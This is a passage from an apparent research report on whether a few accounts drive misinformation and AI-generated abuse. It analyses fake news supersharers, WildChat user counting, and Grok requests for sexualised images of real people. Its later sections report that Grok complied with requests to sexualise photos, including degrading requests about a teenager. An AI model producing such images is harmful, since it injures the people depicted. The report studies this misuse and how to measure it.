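A rough calculation suggests that the choice of total explains only part of the disagreement. Low-credibility links appeared in about 1.5% of vaccine tweets. If anti-vaccine content had also made up 1.5% of the views of vaccine content on Facebook, the twelve's 0.05% would have been at most about 3% of the anti-vaccine views, which is well above 0.05% but far below 73%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the unrepresentative sample, the rules for crediting content and the difference between shares and views. Facebook could have narrowed the gap by publishing the twelve's share of views of anti-vaccine content, but Bickert's post did not include that figure.

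Pierri and colleagues also found that Kennedy's account earned 13.4% of all retweets of low-credibility vaccine content, about three and a half times as many as the next account. This is good evidence that one of the twelve had an outsized role on Twitter, but it does not test CCDH's much larger claim about Facebook. Nogara, Vishnuprasad and colleagues (2022) do not test that claim either. They started from CCDH's list and studied the twelve's sharing strategies and favourite sources on Twitter. Their abstract describes the 65% as a share of Covid-19 misinformation on social media, but CCDH measured only a sample of anti-vaccine content from two platforms.

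The 73% also isn't a top share in the usual sense, because CCDH picked the twelve for their large followings and high output and did not rank every source in the sample. A different twelve might have had a larger share, so the top twelve sources in that sample produced at least 73%.

The same choices arise with harmful AI content. On the hypothetical Platform A, each of the ten prolific accounts made 10% of the harmful AI posts and 0.1% of all posts. Both percentages are correct, but only the first shows what share of the harmful AI posts a moderator would remove by suspending one of these accounts. Dividing by all AI-generated posts would give a third percentage, since much AI content is harmless.

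Even a well-chosen total may include content that shouldn't be counted. Pierri and colleagues labelled whole websites rather than individual articles, then checked 50 links by hand. They judged 38 to be misinformation and seven to be factual. Labelling by source would count an accurate article as misinformation if an account shared it from an unreliable website. Similarly, labelling every output of a "nudifier" app as abusive would include pictures that people had made of themselves.

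Repeated attempts are harder to count. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Over a third involved generating fiction, and a small number of heavy users dominated. One user returned over several days to the same story about a time-travelling news editor, changing a few details each time, in more than 30 similar conversations. These could be counted as 30 items or as one. Similarly, someone who needs 30 attempts to make a convincing fake image of one person has made 30 requests but perhaps harmed one victim. If heavy users are also the ones who keep revising, counting requests will usually make misuse look more concentrated than counting victims or finished images would. Requests are a sensible unit for measuring how people use a system, but counting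 victims measures harm more directly.

### Accounts, people and operators

Data are usually sorted by account, and an account may not correspond to a person. If the most active user in Group X had spread the same 30 posts across 15 accounts, two posts each, the list would have 24 accounts instead of ten. The largest account would hold 20% of the posts instead of 60%, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.24 instead of 0.664. The figures would no longer show the dominant user, even though the harm would be the same.

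Sharing a network address or account has the opposite effect. If a hundred people make one harmful request each, the Gini coefficient is 0. If 30 of them use the same university network and the researchers identify users by network address, they count 71 "users", one of whom made 30 requests. The coefficient rises to 0.29, and an apparent superspreader accounts for 30% of the total. An organisational account shared by many employees causes the same problem.

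The twelve anti-vaccine campaigners are a real example of people with many accounts. Bickert reported that Facebook had removed over three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to them and had penalised nearly two dozen more. That is around 60, or about five for each of the twelve, not counting those Facebook left alone. Ahmed noted that one of the twelve, Rizza Islam, had recently opened a new Instagram account and already had nearly 65,000 followers. A ranking by account would have treated that account as a new user. CCDH grouped the accounts by the people and organisations behind them, but one of its twelve entries is a couple, Ty and Charlene Bollinger, so the list covers thirteen people.

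The gap between accounts and people can be wider on AI services, because a program can send requests on behalf of many people or pretend to be many people. Even ordinary users can be hard to tell apart, as in WildChat, a dataset of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT models through a website. The public data identify each user only by a hashed IP address, a code that is always the same for the same network address. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identifies users by a combination of logins and cookies, and warned that WildChat's method is far less reliable. One person who moves from home to a phone network can be counted as two users, and colleagues who share an office connection can be counted as one.

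To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses associated with more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses (about 0.17% of the total) and about 677,000 conversations (about 21% of the total), leaving 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses.

Excluding users with more than 161 conversations was reasonable for Hicke and Tomlinson, who wanted to know how ordinary users' habits change over time. For measuring concentration, neither the filtered nor the unfiltered data is reliable on its own. If these users are kept, a researcher could conclude that a tiny group of users dominates WildChat, although some of those "users" were presumably campuses, offices or automated programs. Dropping them might remove the people a concentration study is looking for.

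The remaining addresses average only 1.4 conversations each. Yet WildChat users most closely resembled Copilot's most active users in what they used the chatbot for. This may be because many regular users' addresses changed, making each person appear as several occasional users, or because experienced chatbot users tried the free site once and left. The addresses alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

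Automated use makes it even harder to decide whom to count. From September 2024, WildChat had huge spikes in daily conversations and in the number of distinct addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson traced them to large batches of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. About 200,000 conversations, 6% of the dataset, opened with the same instructions for a chatbot persona in a group chat for players of an online game. Whoever wrote those instructions was probably running a bot that many players talked to. A harmful reply could then be counted against the bot's operator, the player who prompted it or the address that sent the request. The operator is the useful unit for cutting off access, since the service can block the whole bot at once, but the player is the one to use when counting how many people want harmful content.

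The text of prompts can sometimes correct errors made by counting users by address. The 30 variations on the story about the news editor are so alike that they almost certainly came from one person. That gives some support to the claim by Gupta and colleagues that heavy users dominate WildChat's fiction, at least against the objection that each heavy user is really many people sharing one address. But matching text can also mislead, because different people can use the same prompt. Another 146,000 WildChat conversations used one template for writing image prompts. Unlike the other nine most common templates, it did not appear mainly in the late spikes, as one would expect if many separate people had copied a popular prompt.

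### Linking accounts and its cost to privacy

A company that wants to count people instead of accounts has to link accounts that share something, such as a payment card, a device, a phone number or a style of prompt. A rule that requires several matches will miss people who carefully keep their accounts separate, but a looser rule will merge members of a household who share a tablet. If the company then suspends linked accounts together, it will punish some members of the household for what others did.

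Linking accounts also exposes more about people who have done nothing wrong. A user may keep one account for work and another for questions about an illness, and linking them undoes that separation. The company would have to check everybody, because it can't know beforehand which accounts belong together. The risk is greater with chatbot conversations, because thirty of them in sequence can identify somebody when no single one would. WildChat publishes the full text of conversations along with each user's hashed IP address, country and state, so anyone can assemble such a sequence.

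The privacy safeguards in the Copilot study make it harder to measure how concentrated misuse is. Before Hicke and Tomlinson received the data, automatic filters removed email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, which are among the best evidence that two accounts have the same owner. The researchers then analyzed files containing only labels and measurements, without the conversations, and reported only figures that combined more than 200 users. This 200-user rule would prevent anyone from publishing the share of misuse that came from the ten worst accounts. It would allow a top 1% share only if there were more than 20,000 contributors, and a top 0.1% share only if there were more than 200,000.

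Researchers can measure concentration without reading anyone's conversations again. To calculate a Gini coefficient or a top share, they need only a code for each account and a count of its harmful requests. The combined share of the ten worst accounts need not reveal who they are, so a company could reasonably make an exception for it in its privacy rules. Linking accounts that appear to share an operator does intrude on people's privacy, but a company that already does this to enforce bans could reuse those links instead of collecting anything new. It could then publish the top shares both by account and by linked group, along with its linking rule. If the top 1% made 40% of harmful requests by account and 70% by linked group, the likely explanation would be that a few operators ran many accounts, unless the rule was loose enough to group unrelated people's accounts together.

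## Do a few accounts drive the spread of misleading and AI-generated content?

Researchers had been measuring the concentration of misleading content for several years before generative AI became common. Most of their studies track how people share links to human-written articles on unreliable news sites. These studies provide a loose benchmark for AI-generated content, because AI images and links to fake news sites take different amounts of effort to make and people share them for different reasons.

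### Retweets of trusted and deceptive news

Glenski and colleagues applied the economists' measures most directly. They collected about 11 million tweets from January 2016 to January 2017 that retweeted or mentioned any of 282 news accounts. They classed 182 accounts as trusted and the other 100 as one of four deceptive types. Clickbait accounts attract readers with misleading headlines, conspiracy accounts offer uncorroborated explanations of events, propaganda accounts mislead people to advance a political or social cause, and disinformation accounts publish fabricated stories. The list of disinformation accounts came from a European Union task force.

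They counted retweets separately for each pair of user and news account, and left out users who never retweeted. Someone who retweeted 20 disinformation accounts ten times each therefore appears as 20 users with ten retweets each instead of one user with 200. This tends to make the most active people look less dominant than they were.

| Type of news account | Gini coefficient | Palma ratio | Tweets per retweeting user |
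|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 0.83 | 20.13 | 11.9 |
| Conspiracy | 0.67 | 5.95 | 3.5 |
| Trusted | 0.57 | 3.68 | 4.6 |
| Propaganda | 0.48 | 2.61 | 2.6 |
| Clickbait | 0.40 | 1.91 | 2.1 |

The Gini coefficients and Palma ratios are for retweets, averaged across the news accounts of each type. The last column is our calculation from the published totals, and it is rough because those totals include mentions as well as retweets.

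The most active 10% of disinformation sharers retweeted it 20 times as much as the least active 40% did. But the sharing of trusted news was also unequal. It was more unequal than the sharing of propaganda and clickbait, two of the four deceptive types, so being deceptive is evidently not enough to make content concentrated.

The contrast is also weaker between individual news accounts than between the averages. When Glenski and colleagues compared single disinformation accounts with single trusted ones, the disinformation account had the higher Gini coefficient in 63% of comparisons, where about 50% would be expected if the two types were alike.

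The ranking may partly reflect how often people retweeted. Everyone on these lists has at least one retweet, so the Gini coefficient is highest when a single user makes all the retweets beyond each user's first. That maximum is about 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the average number of retweets per user. It is 0.52 for clickbait, which has an average of 2.1, and 0.92 for disinformation, which has an average of 11.9. Clickbait could therefore hardly have matched disinformation's coefficient, even if one user had made all the additional retweets. A higher average also raises the Palma ratio when many users have only one retweet each, as explained earlier. But the average doesn't explain the whole ranking, since trusted news has a higher average than conspiracy news but a lower Gini coefficient.

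For tweets that mentioned disinformation accounts, the Gini coefficient was 0.68 and the Palma ratio 6.49, both well below the figures for retweets. A retweet takes one click, which makes it easier for a few people or programs to produce many. Glenski and colleagues kept automated accounts in their main data, so the Gini coefficient of 0.83 may partly reflect bot activity. But they found similar inequality in a sample of 66,171 personal accounts that often interacted with deceptive sources, where the Gini coefficient for disinformation was at least 0.75 in every gender, age, income and education group they compared.

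### Fake news in two US elections

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, linked US voter records to Twitter accounts to build a panel of 16,442 registered voters who were active around the 2016 election. They counted the panel's links to about 300 websites that imitated news outlets but lacked their editorial standards. Just 0.1% of the panel shared 79.8% of these links.

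This group is the 0.1% that later studies often cite, and it contains about 16 accounts. Its median member tweeted 71 times a day, compared with once every ten days for the median panel member. Because the group is so small, adding or removing one very prolific voter from the panel could have changed the result noticeably.

These accounts' high overall activity explains only part of their dominance. The 38 accounts that shared the most political links, 1% of the panel members who shared any, posted 49% of all political links and 82% of links to fake news.

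*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with a panel forty times as large. Of 664,391 registered voters, 2,107 (0.3%) shared 80% of the fake news. About five times as many people, 11,199 (1.7%), accounted for 80% of other political news. The increase from 0.1% to 0.3% between the elections does not establish that fake news sharing became more widespread, because the 0.1% figure is based on so few people and the list of fake news sites had changed.

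Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked whether the heavy sharing seen with political news is normal on Twitter for any topic that attracts enthusiasts. They took a tenth of the panel's tweets, about 12 million, grouped them into topics by computer and calculated a Gini coefficient for each topic. Fake news was more concentrated than 99% of the topics. It was also more concentrated than topics with a similar number of tweets or users, so its size does not explain the result. With 300 topics, the most common coefficient was only about 0.25, so they must have counted only the people who posted on each topic. The topics averaged 40,000 tweets each and the panel had 664,391 people, so including people who didn't post on a topic would have pushed a typical coefficient above 0.9.

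Baribi-Bartov and colleagues also found that the 1,639 people who shared 80% of the fake news in August shared 67% of it from September to November. Their share would have dropped much further if they had topped the August ranking by luck.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that at most 7.1% of the 2,107 heavy sharers in 2020 were bots, and found no sign of unusual posting hours or automation apps. The heavy sharers were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. Retweets made up three-quarters of the average heavy sharer's tweets. Most of this retweeting seems to have been done by hand, although the tests could have missed sophisticated automation. Grinberg and colleagues, by contrast, had suspected that many of the heaviest sharers in 2016 were "cyborgs", accounts that people run with the help of automation.

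Both headline percentages use the whole panel as their base, including voters who shared no fake news. Among contributors, sharing is still strongly concentrated, but less extremely. Grinberg and colleagues' figures imply that about 3,800 panel members shared political links, of whom 6%, or about 230, shared any fake news. The 16 heaviest sharers were therefore about 7% of contributors, compared with 0.1% of voters. In 2020, the 2,107 heaviest sharers were under 17% of contributors, since another 10,464 people shared at least three fake news links. The 7% and 17% figures are calculated here from the published counts.

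### Supersharers and superspreaders

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues ranked the panel by the number of fake news links each person shared and went down the list until they reached 80% of the total. They call the 2,107 people in this group "supersharers". The fewer people it takes to reach 80%, the more concentrated the sharing.

"Superspreader" often has a different meaning. Chen and colleagues and DeVerna and colleagues both use it for accounts in the top 1% by the score described earlier, which combines how much an account posts with how often others retweet it. The score was first used to rank scientists by their citations. DeVerna and colleagues used it in 2024 to find accounts that spread low-credibility content on Twitter, and Chen and colleagues took it from them.

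Chen and colleagues identified 303 superspreaders, 175 for text and 128 for images, by taking the top 1% of the 17,584 text accounts and 12,898 image accounts that passed their filters for activity and retweets. A fixed percentage cutoff always produces some superspreaders, even if every account has nearly the same score, so the count of 303 is not evidence that a few accounts dominate.

The label "superspreader" also doesn't imply harm. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) applies the same 1% threshold to accounts that discussed scientific papers on Twitter. Most of the superspreaders it classes as "conformist" were doctors or scientists working in fields related to COVID-19.

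The two methods can also pick out different accounts. Suppose one account retweets 5,000 fake news stories and writes nothing, while another writes 50 false posts that get 1,000 retweets each. The first is a supersharer with a superspreader score of zero. The second has a score of 50 but may have shared too little to count as a supersharer. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, call accounts of the first kind "amplifiers" and use "super-spreaders" only for accounts whose original posts go viral. They found that super-spreader traits dominated the very top of their ranking of misinformation spreaders, while heavy resharing became more common further down.

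In these terms, most of the supersharers of 2020 were amplifiers, since only about 6% of the average supersharer's tweets were original. Their dominance shows that a few people did most of the fake news sharing among registered voters, but not that a few people wrote most of the fake news.

### AI-generated content in the 2024 election

Chen and colleagues looked for the same kind of concentration in AI-generated content. They used 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images about the election, from 3.1 million accounts. To detect AI text, they trained a language model on tweets from the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed, and on imitations of those tweets by four AI models. To detect AI images, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a yes-or-no answer on each image.

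They reported that roughly 3% of "text sharers" accounted for 80% of the AI text, and 10% of "image sharers" for 80% of the AI images. The published counts show that the 3% cannot be a share of the accounts that posted AI text, although the comparison with fake news in the opening section treated it as one.

About 339,000 tweets (1.37%) contained AI text, and 170,980 accounts posted at least one of them. This means 3% of those accounts cannot have posted 80% of the AI text, because that would leave about 68,000 tweets for the other 166,000 accounts, fewer than one each. Similarly, 88,045 accounts posted about 275,000 AI images, so 10% of them cannot have posted 80% of the images, because that would leave only 55,000 images for the other 79,000 accounts.

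The figures do fit if the base is every account that posted any text, or any image, about the election. The accounts outside the top group posted at most 68,000 AI tweets in total and at least one each, so there were at most 68,000 of these accounts. The top group must then have had at least 103,000 members, which is about 3.3% of the 3.1 million accounts that posted text, but 60% of the accounts that posted AI text. For images, 10% of the 379,025 accounts that posted any image is about 37,900, or 43% of the accounts that posted AI images. *Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later version limited to images, attributes 80% of the AI images to "around 10% of users", which is consistent with this reading.

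| Content | Accounts that shared 80% of it, as a share of everyone on the list | The same accounts as a share of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news, 2016 | 0.1% of registered voters in the panel | About 7% |
| Fake news, 2020 | 0.3% of registered voters in the panel | Under 17% |
| AI images, 2024 | About 10% of accounts that posted an image | About 43% |
| AI text, 2024 | About 3% of accounts that posted text | At least 60% |

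The last column contains calculations made here from the published counts. They change two conclusions.

Chen and colleagues correctly remarked that the sharing of AI content is less skewed than the sharing of fake news. The opening section was wrong that most of this gap disappears for text when both figures use a wide base, because it relied on the mistaken reading of the 3%. The gap holds for both text and images, on either base. The wide bases still differ somewhat, because the voter panels include people who never posted about politics, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only accounts that had posted about the election. Limiting the 2016 panel to the about 3,800 people who shared political links raises the 0.1% to about 0.4%, still far below 3%.

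Chen and colleagues' second conclusion is that AI text is more concentrated than AI images. This holds when all accounts that posted text are compared with all accounts that posted images, but the order reverses when only accounts that shared AI content are counted. It took at least 60% of AI text sharers to produce 80% of the AI text, but only about 43% of AI image sharers to produce 80% of the AI images. The order reverses because only 5.5% of the accounts that posted text had posted any AI text, while 23% of those that posted images had posted an AI image.

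Contributors averaged only two AI tweets each, which limits how much a few accounts could have dominated. By the formula for the maximum, the Gini coefficient among AI text sharers was at most about 0.5. For images, which averaged about three per contributor, the maximum is about 0.68. Both detectors made some mistakes, and false flags tend to be spread across many accounts that never used AI, so the real AI content may have been more concentrated than these figures suggest.

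### AI-generated content that misleads

None of the figures from Chen and colleagues measures harm, because their detectors flagged every AI-generated item, including jokes, illustrations and tweets that someone had asked a chatbot to polish. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 239,526 Instagram images from the same election and found that Democratic-leaning users tended to use AI images to support their own side, while Republican-leaning users more often used them to attack the other. Some of these images may well have been deceptive or abusive, but knowing that AI made them isn't enough to tell.

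Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, come closer to measuring harmful content. They used Community Notes, which are corrections that volunteers write for posts on X. A note becomes public only if users with differing views rate it as helpful. From January 2023 to January 2025, public notes marked 82,076 posts as misleading. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to identify the notes that described AI-generated content, and found them on 6,024 of these posts, or 7.3%.

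The authors of these posts averaged 1.44 AI-generated misleading posts each, against 2.43 for authors of other misleading posts. That is enough to limit how concentrated the AI posts can have been. An average of 1.44 means that the 6,024 posts came from about 4,200 accounts. Each account made at least one, which leaves about 1,800 further posts. Even if the most active 10% of accounts had made all of those, they would have produced only about 38% of the total. The equivalent limit for other misleading posts is about 63%. (These limits are calculations made here from the averages.)

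So a few accounts did not post most of the AI-generated misinformation in this sample. The difference between 38% and 63% is less informative, because people have fewer chances to post rarer content repeatedly. For example, someone with ten misleading posts, one of them made with AI, counts as a one-time author of AI misinformation and a nine-time author of non-AI misinformation.

The sample also favours posts that people noticed. An account that publishes hundreds of AI images to a tiny audience may never receive a note, so Community Notes could miss the mass production that AI makes easy. The posts that did receive notes were not all serious. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate the AI posts, and it put 38% in the lowest category for potential harm and 77% in the lowest category for believability.

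A third of the AI-generated misleading posts contained video. The average of 1.44 covers text, images and video together, so it doesn't show whether a few accounts dominate AI video.

Concentration was much stronger on Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces four accounts to a single human operator. They posted at least 118,455 of the platform's 447,043 comments, or 26%, nearly all on 5 February 2026. Another 39% had no author name. If the same operator posted those too, one person produced about two-thirds of the total, but nobody can tell from the account names. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that a minority of agents produced the platform's political propaganda, which was rare overall. Moltbook is unusual because programs do the posting, but it shows how quickly one operator can dominate a platform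 when producing text takes almost no effort.

### From posts to reach

Yang, Pierri and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, collected posts about the pandemic from Twitter and Facebook between January and October 2020 and picked out those that linked to any of 674 low-credibility websites. For each website, they calculated how concentrated the original posts were among the accounts that linked to it and, separately, how concentrated the retweets or reshares of those posts were.

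Their measure is 1 minus the normalised entropy, so 0 means every account had an equal share and 1 means one account had everything. Suppose 100 accounts each post one link to a website. The concentration of posts is 0. If one post gets 901 retweets and the other 99 get one each, the concentration of retweets is 0.83.

On both Twitter and Facebook, retweets and reshares were significantly more concentrated than original posts. For example, 2,821 Facebook pages and groups posted links to the website The Gateway Pundit, but its official page received 68% of the reshares. On Twitter, its official account received about 20% of the retweets, and 10,410 other accounts divided the rest. Verified accounts, whose identity the platform had confirmed, were under 2% of the accounts that posted low-credibility links on Twitter, but they received almost 40% of the retweets. On Facebook, they were 4.5%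 of the accounts and received almost 70% of the reshares.

Yang and colleagues' Facebook data covered mainly large pages and public groups, so the Facebook percentages don't extend to ordinary users' posts. The Gateway Pundit's page received 68% of the reshares, but many different people may have done the resharing, so the concentration of sources doesn't show that a few users did most of the resharing.

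The supersharers of 2020 shared 80% of the panel's fake news, but only 5.2% of the panel followed any of them. According to Baribi-Bartov and colleagues, 24.4% of the fake news that an average follower could have seen came from supersharers, and 11.3% of followers got fake news from nobody else. The 5.2% and 24.4% figures probably understate the influence of heavy sharers in general, because the panel covered only about 3% of American adults on Twitter and its members presumably also followed heavy sharers outside it.

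Exposure describes the audience, so it differs from this kind of reach, though people sometimes confuse the two. Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of their panel received 80% of the exposures to fake news in their feeds. That figure doesn't measure how many accounts put the fake news there. On the same panel, about 164 people accounted for 80% of exposures and only 16 accounted for 80% of shares, so exposure was less concentrated than sharing.

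"Exposure" here means that an account someone followed had posted a link, whether or not the person saw it. The median member of the most exposed group had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, or one every 18 seconds around the clock, which is more than anyone reads. People who follow thousands of accounts miss most of what those accounts post, so actual viewing was probably less concentrated than the 1% figure suggests.

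In the 2016 data, exposure was also concentrated among sources, with seven fake news websites accounting for more than half of all exposures to fake news. A moderator could have reduced exposure substantially by limiting links to those sites, without identifying any heavy sharers.

There is less evidence on the reach of AI-generated content. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misleading posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average (about 596,000) than other misleading posts did (882,000), although a few celebrities can raise such averages a great deal. After adjusting for followers, topic, type of media and other differences, the researchers estimated that the AI-generated posts received 16% more reposts and 12% more impressions (times X displayed them). If smaller accounts can reach large audiences this way, a ranking by followers will miss some of the accounts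 that spread this content widely.

Recommendation systems are one likely reason a few accounts can reach so many people. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Many belonged to spammers or scammers, and some formed clusters run by the same administrators. One apparently AI-generated picture of a kitchen drew 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

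DiResta and Goldstein selected the pages because they posted many AI images, so the sample cannot show what share of all such images came from a few pages. They also explain that Facebook's recommendations can show a page's posts to people who don't follow it. Between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, the share of Facebook feed views that went to recommended posts from unfollowed pages rose from 8% to 24%. DiResta and Goldstein began to see more AI images in their own feeds after clicking on a few for their research.

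Paying for visibility may also help accounts spread content. Chen and colleagues found that 83% of the superspreaders of AI images they identified subscribed to X Premium, which gives an account priority in replies and searches. The subscription may have helped these accounts get retweets, or accounts that already had an audience may have been more willing to pay for it.

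## Is misuse of a deployed AI system concentrated among a few of its users?

Fontana and colleagues used public requests to Grok to count how many sexualised images of real people each account had obtained. Unlike shared posts, these requests show who asked the AI system to make the harmful content.

In the sample, 19,998 accounts asked Grok for an image between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Of these, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case, meaning a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok produced it. These 839 accounts had 1,526 confirmed cases in total.

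### One-time and repeat requesters on Grok

| Group | Accounts | Share of the 839 accounts | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time requesters | 669 | 79.7% | 669 | 43.8% |
| Repeat requesters outside the top nine | 161 | 19.2% | 548 | 35.9% |
| Nine most active requesters | 9 | 1.1% | 309 | 20.2% |

Fontana and colleagues published the counts for one-time requesters, for all 170 repeat requesters and for the top nine. We got the middle row by subtraction and calculated the Gini coefficients and thresholds below from the same counts.

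Four in five of the 839 accounts had a single case, but the 170 repeat requesters had 56% of the 1,526 cases, and just nine accounts had a fifth of all cases. The average account had 1.8 cases. If each account is instead counted once for every case it had, the average is at least 8.6.

"Dominate" is a fair word for the repeat requesters as a group but a stretch for the top nine accounts, since other accounts had four-fifths of the cases. Fontana and colleagues similarly describe a broad group of users in which a smaller group of repeat requesters accounts for a disproportionate share. Repeat requesters contributed substantially throughout the study period, so their 56% share does not come from one unusual day.

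The Gini coefficient among the 839 requesters is between about 0.39 and 0.42. The lower figure comes from assuming that everyone within a row of the table had the same number of cases. The Lorenz curve then passes through two known points: the 79.7% of accounts with the fewest cases have 43.8% of all cases, and the 98.9% with the fewest have 79.8%. The area under the curve is 0.303, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.303 = 0.394. The upper figure comes from the most unequal division of cases that still fits the published totals.

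Among all 19,998 image users, the Gini coefficient is about 0.975. Most of that comes from the users with no cases. If the 839 requesters had all had the same number of cases, the coefficient would still have been 0.958.

The share of accounts behind 80% of the cases also differs greatly between the two lists. Repeat requesters supply 857 of the 1,221 cases needed to reach 80%, and the other 364 must come from one-time requesters, which brings the total to 534 accounts. Those accounts are 64% of the requesters but only 2.7% of the image users. The same result can therefore look like wide participation or like the work of a small group, depending on which list is used.

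The 80% threshold is a poor test of whether a few accounts dominate these data. If one account had 688 cases and the other 838 had one each, reaching 80% of cases would still take 534 accounts, because each one-time requester adds only one case. The Gini coefficient would be 0.45, not much higher than the actual figure. Neither measure can vary much when the average is as low as 1.8 cases per account. The share of cases from the nine most active accounts would more than double, from 20% to 46%, so it is the most useful of the three measures for these data.

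Fontana and colleagues did not publish separate counts for the nine accounts. The accounts averaged 34 cases each, but the totals would also fit one account with 277 cases and eight with four each. The published counts are not enough to distinguish one account with 18% of all cases from nine accounts with about 2% each, which would be a different problem.

The heaviest requesters did not each target a single celebrity. The public figures that the researchers' software identified most often appeared in 28 conversations each, so an account with 34 or more cases must have targeted more than one person, or someone the software did not recognise.

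Several features of the sample affect how to read the table:

- "One-time" means once in the sample. The researchers checked Grok's replies at random moments and retrieved about twenty recent conversations each time, so some one-time requesters probably had other cases that they missed.
- On 9 January, before the study began, X had limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The paywall may have kept out casual users, which would make repeat requesters more prominent.
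- The 839 accounts are those that succeeded. Someone who asked repeatedly and never got an image does not appear among them.
- In 57 of the 1,526 cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so those images may have been consensual.

Even if all users were equally inclined to misuse Grok, some would make repeat requests by chance, and people who request many images of any kind have more opportunities to do so. The table alone therefore doesn't show that the users behind the nine accounts were unusually determined to make sexualised images.

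### Grok before the paywall

xAI had added image editing to Grok in December 2025, and users quickly began to sexualise photographs of other people. Two organisations collected data during the weeks that followed. Both reports contain information about users, but neither contains enough to calculate how concentrated the misuse was.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About 8,500 users had requested them, an average of 2.4 images each. An AI model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis.

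That is about 10,600 images, but the report does not give the number of users behind them. All 8,500 users could have requested at least one, or a single user could have requested all 10,600, since the remaining 9,400 images are enough for everyone else to have requested one each. Wide participation seems much more likely, because a handful of accounts could have produced them all only by appearing in the sample thousands of times within eight days. But the published totals do not rule out a small group with hundreds of images each.

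The 53% also isn't comparable with the roughly 3% of image conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. Bouchaud counted images by what the people in them were wearing, regardless of what users had requested. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualise a real person, and their data begin after X announced its restrictions. They say they cannot tell whether the problem had grown or shrunk since January.

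Bouchaud also describes a post in which a teenager shared a picture of herself and users replied with a series of degrading requests about her. Grok complied. If each request came from a different account, all of those accounts could count as one-time requesters, and data on requesters alone would not show that the abuse was heavily concentrated on one victim.

*Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience, covers a single hour of 7 January 2026. Its analysts collected 1,625 requests for Grok to alter images of people, 1,168 of them about women and 457 about men. They reported that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial proportion of the abuse, and listed the twenty most active accounts, with locations for sixteen. Six of the twenty had joined X in 2025, but several others were older, so the accounts were not all created for this purpose.

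CIR did not publish how many requests any of the twenty made. Adding up those counts and dividing by 1,625 would have given a top share. Without them, "prolific" could mean five or a hundred requests in an hour.

Even if the missing counts were available, the figure would apply only to the requests that CIR's keyword search could find, and CIR warns that searching this way introduced selection bias. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording. A keyword search is especially good at finding people who paste the same words repeatedly, and it may miss those who phrase each request differently. An hour is also too short to distinguish someone who misuses Grok every day from someone who did so on one afternoon.

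The January evidence supports the claim that some users made many requests and, less directly, that many users took part. It does not provide a figure to compare with the 20% for the top nine accounts in February and March.

### Makers of sexual deepfakes on 4chan and Civitai

Some people who want a fake nude ask another person to make it instead of using an AI tool themselves. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied this practice on a board of 4chan, an online forum that requires no registration. Some users post requests, and others, whom the researchers call providers, answer with AI-generated images and videos.

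Researchers collected 80,366 posts from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 items of synthetic sexual imagery. Of these items, 56% targeted non-celebrities. The most prolific provider posted 780 items, or 3.2% of the total.

Most posters on the board are impossible to tell apart because about 91% of posts appeared under the default name "Anonymous". Cui and colleagues did not try to work out who wrote those posts and instead studied posters who used another name. They found 61 "active providers", which they defined as named posters with at least five items.

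These 61 providers posted 4,981 items, or about 21% of the total. The ten most active posted 65% of those items, or 13.5% of everything on the board. Calculated from these totals, the Gini coefficient among the 61 is at least 0.51. It isn't comparable with the figure for Grok, because providers were included here only if they had at least five items, while one case was enough for Grok.

Cui and colleagues conclude that a small core of producers sustains the board. Their counts support this only in part. The remaining 19,124 items, almost four-fifths of the total, could have come from thousands of people who posted a few each or from several dozen who posted hundreds. The 13.5% is best read as a minimum for the ten most productive people, since an unnamed poster may have produced more than any of the ten, and the ten may have posted other items anonymously. (It also assumes that each name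 belonged to one person, which 4chan does not check.)

The evidence for a small core is stronger for influence than for output. Active providers started all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. Some of that increase may have moved from other threads, because people ask where they expect an answer. Six of the ten most active providers started threads with rules about whom they would depict, and 17 of the 61 providers gave others practical advice on making such images. A provider who chooses the targets and teaches others to make images clearly matters more than a count of their images would suggest.

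The count also attributes each item to the person who posted it rather than the person who requested it. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests and matched 22.6% of them to a response. A provider with 780 items may have served hundreds of requesters who don't appear in the ranking of producers. Grok users can request images directly, without a provider. A low concentration of requesters on Grok and a high concentration of producers on 4chan could therefore reflect the same underlying demand.

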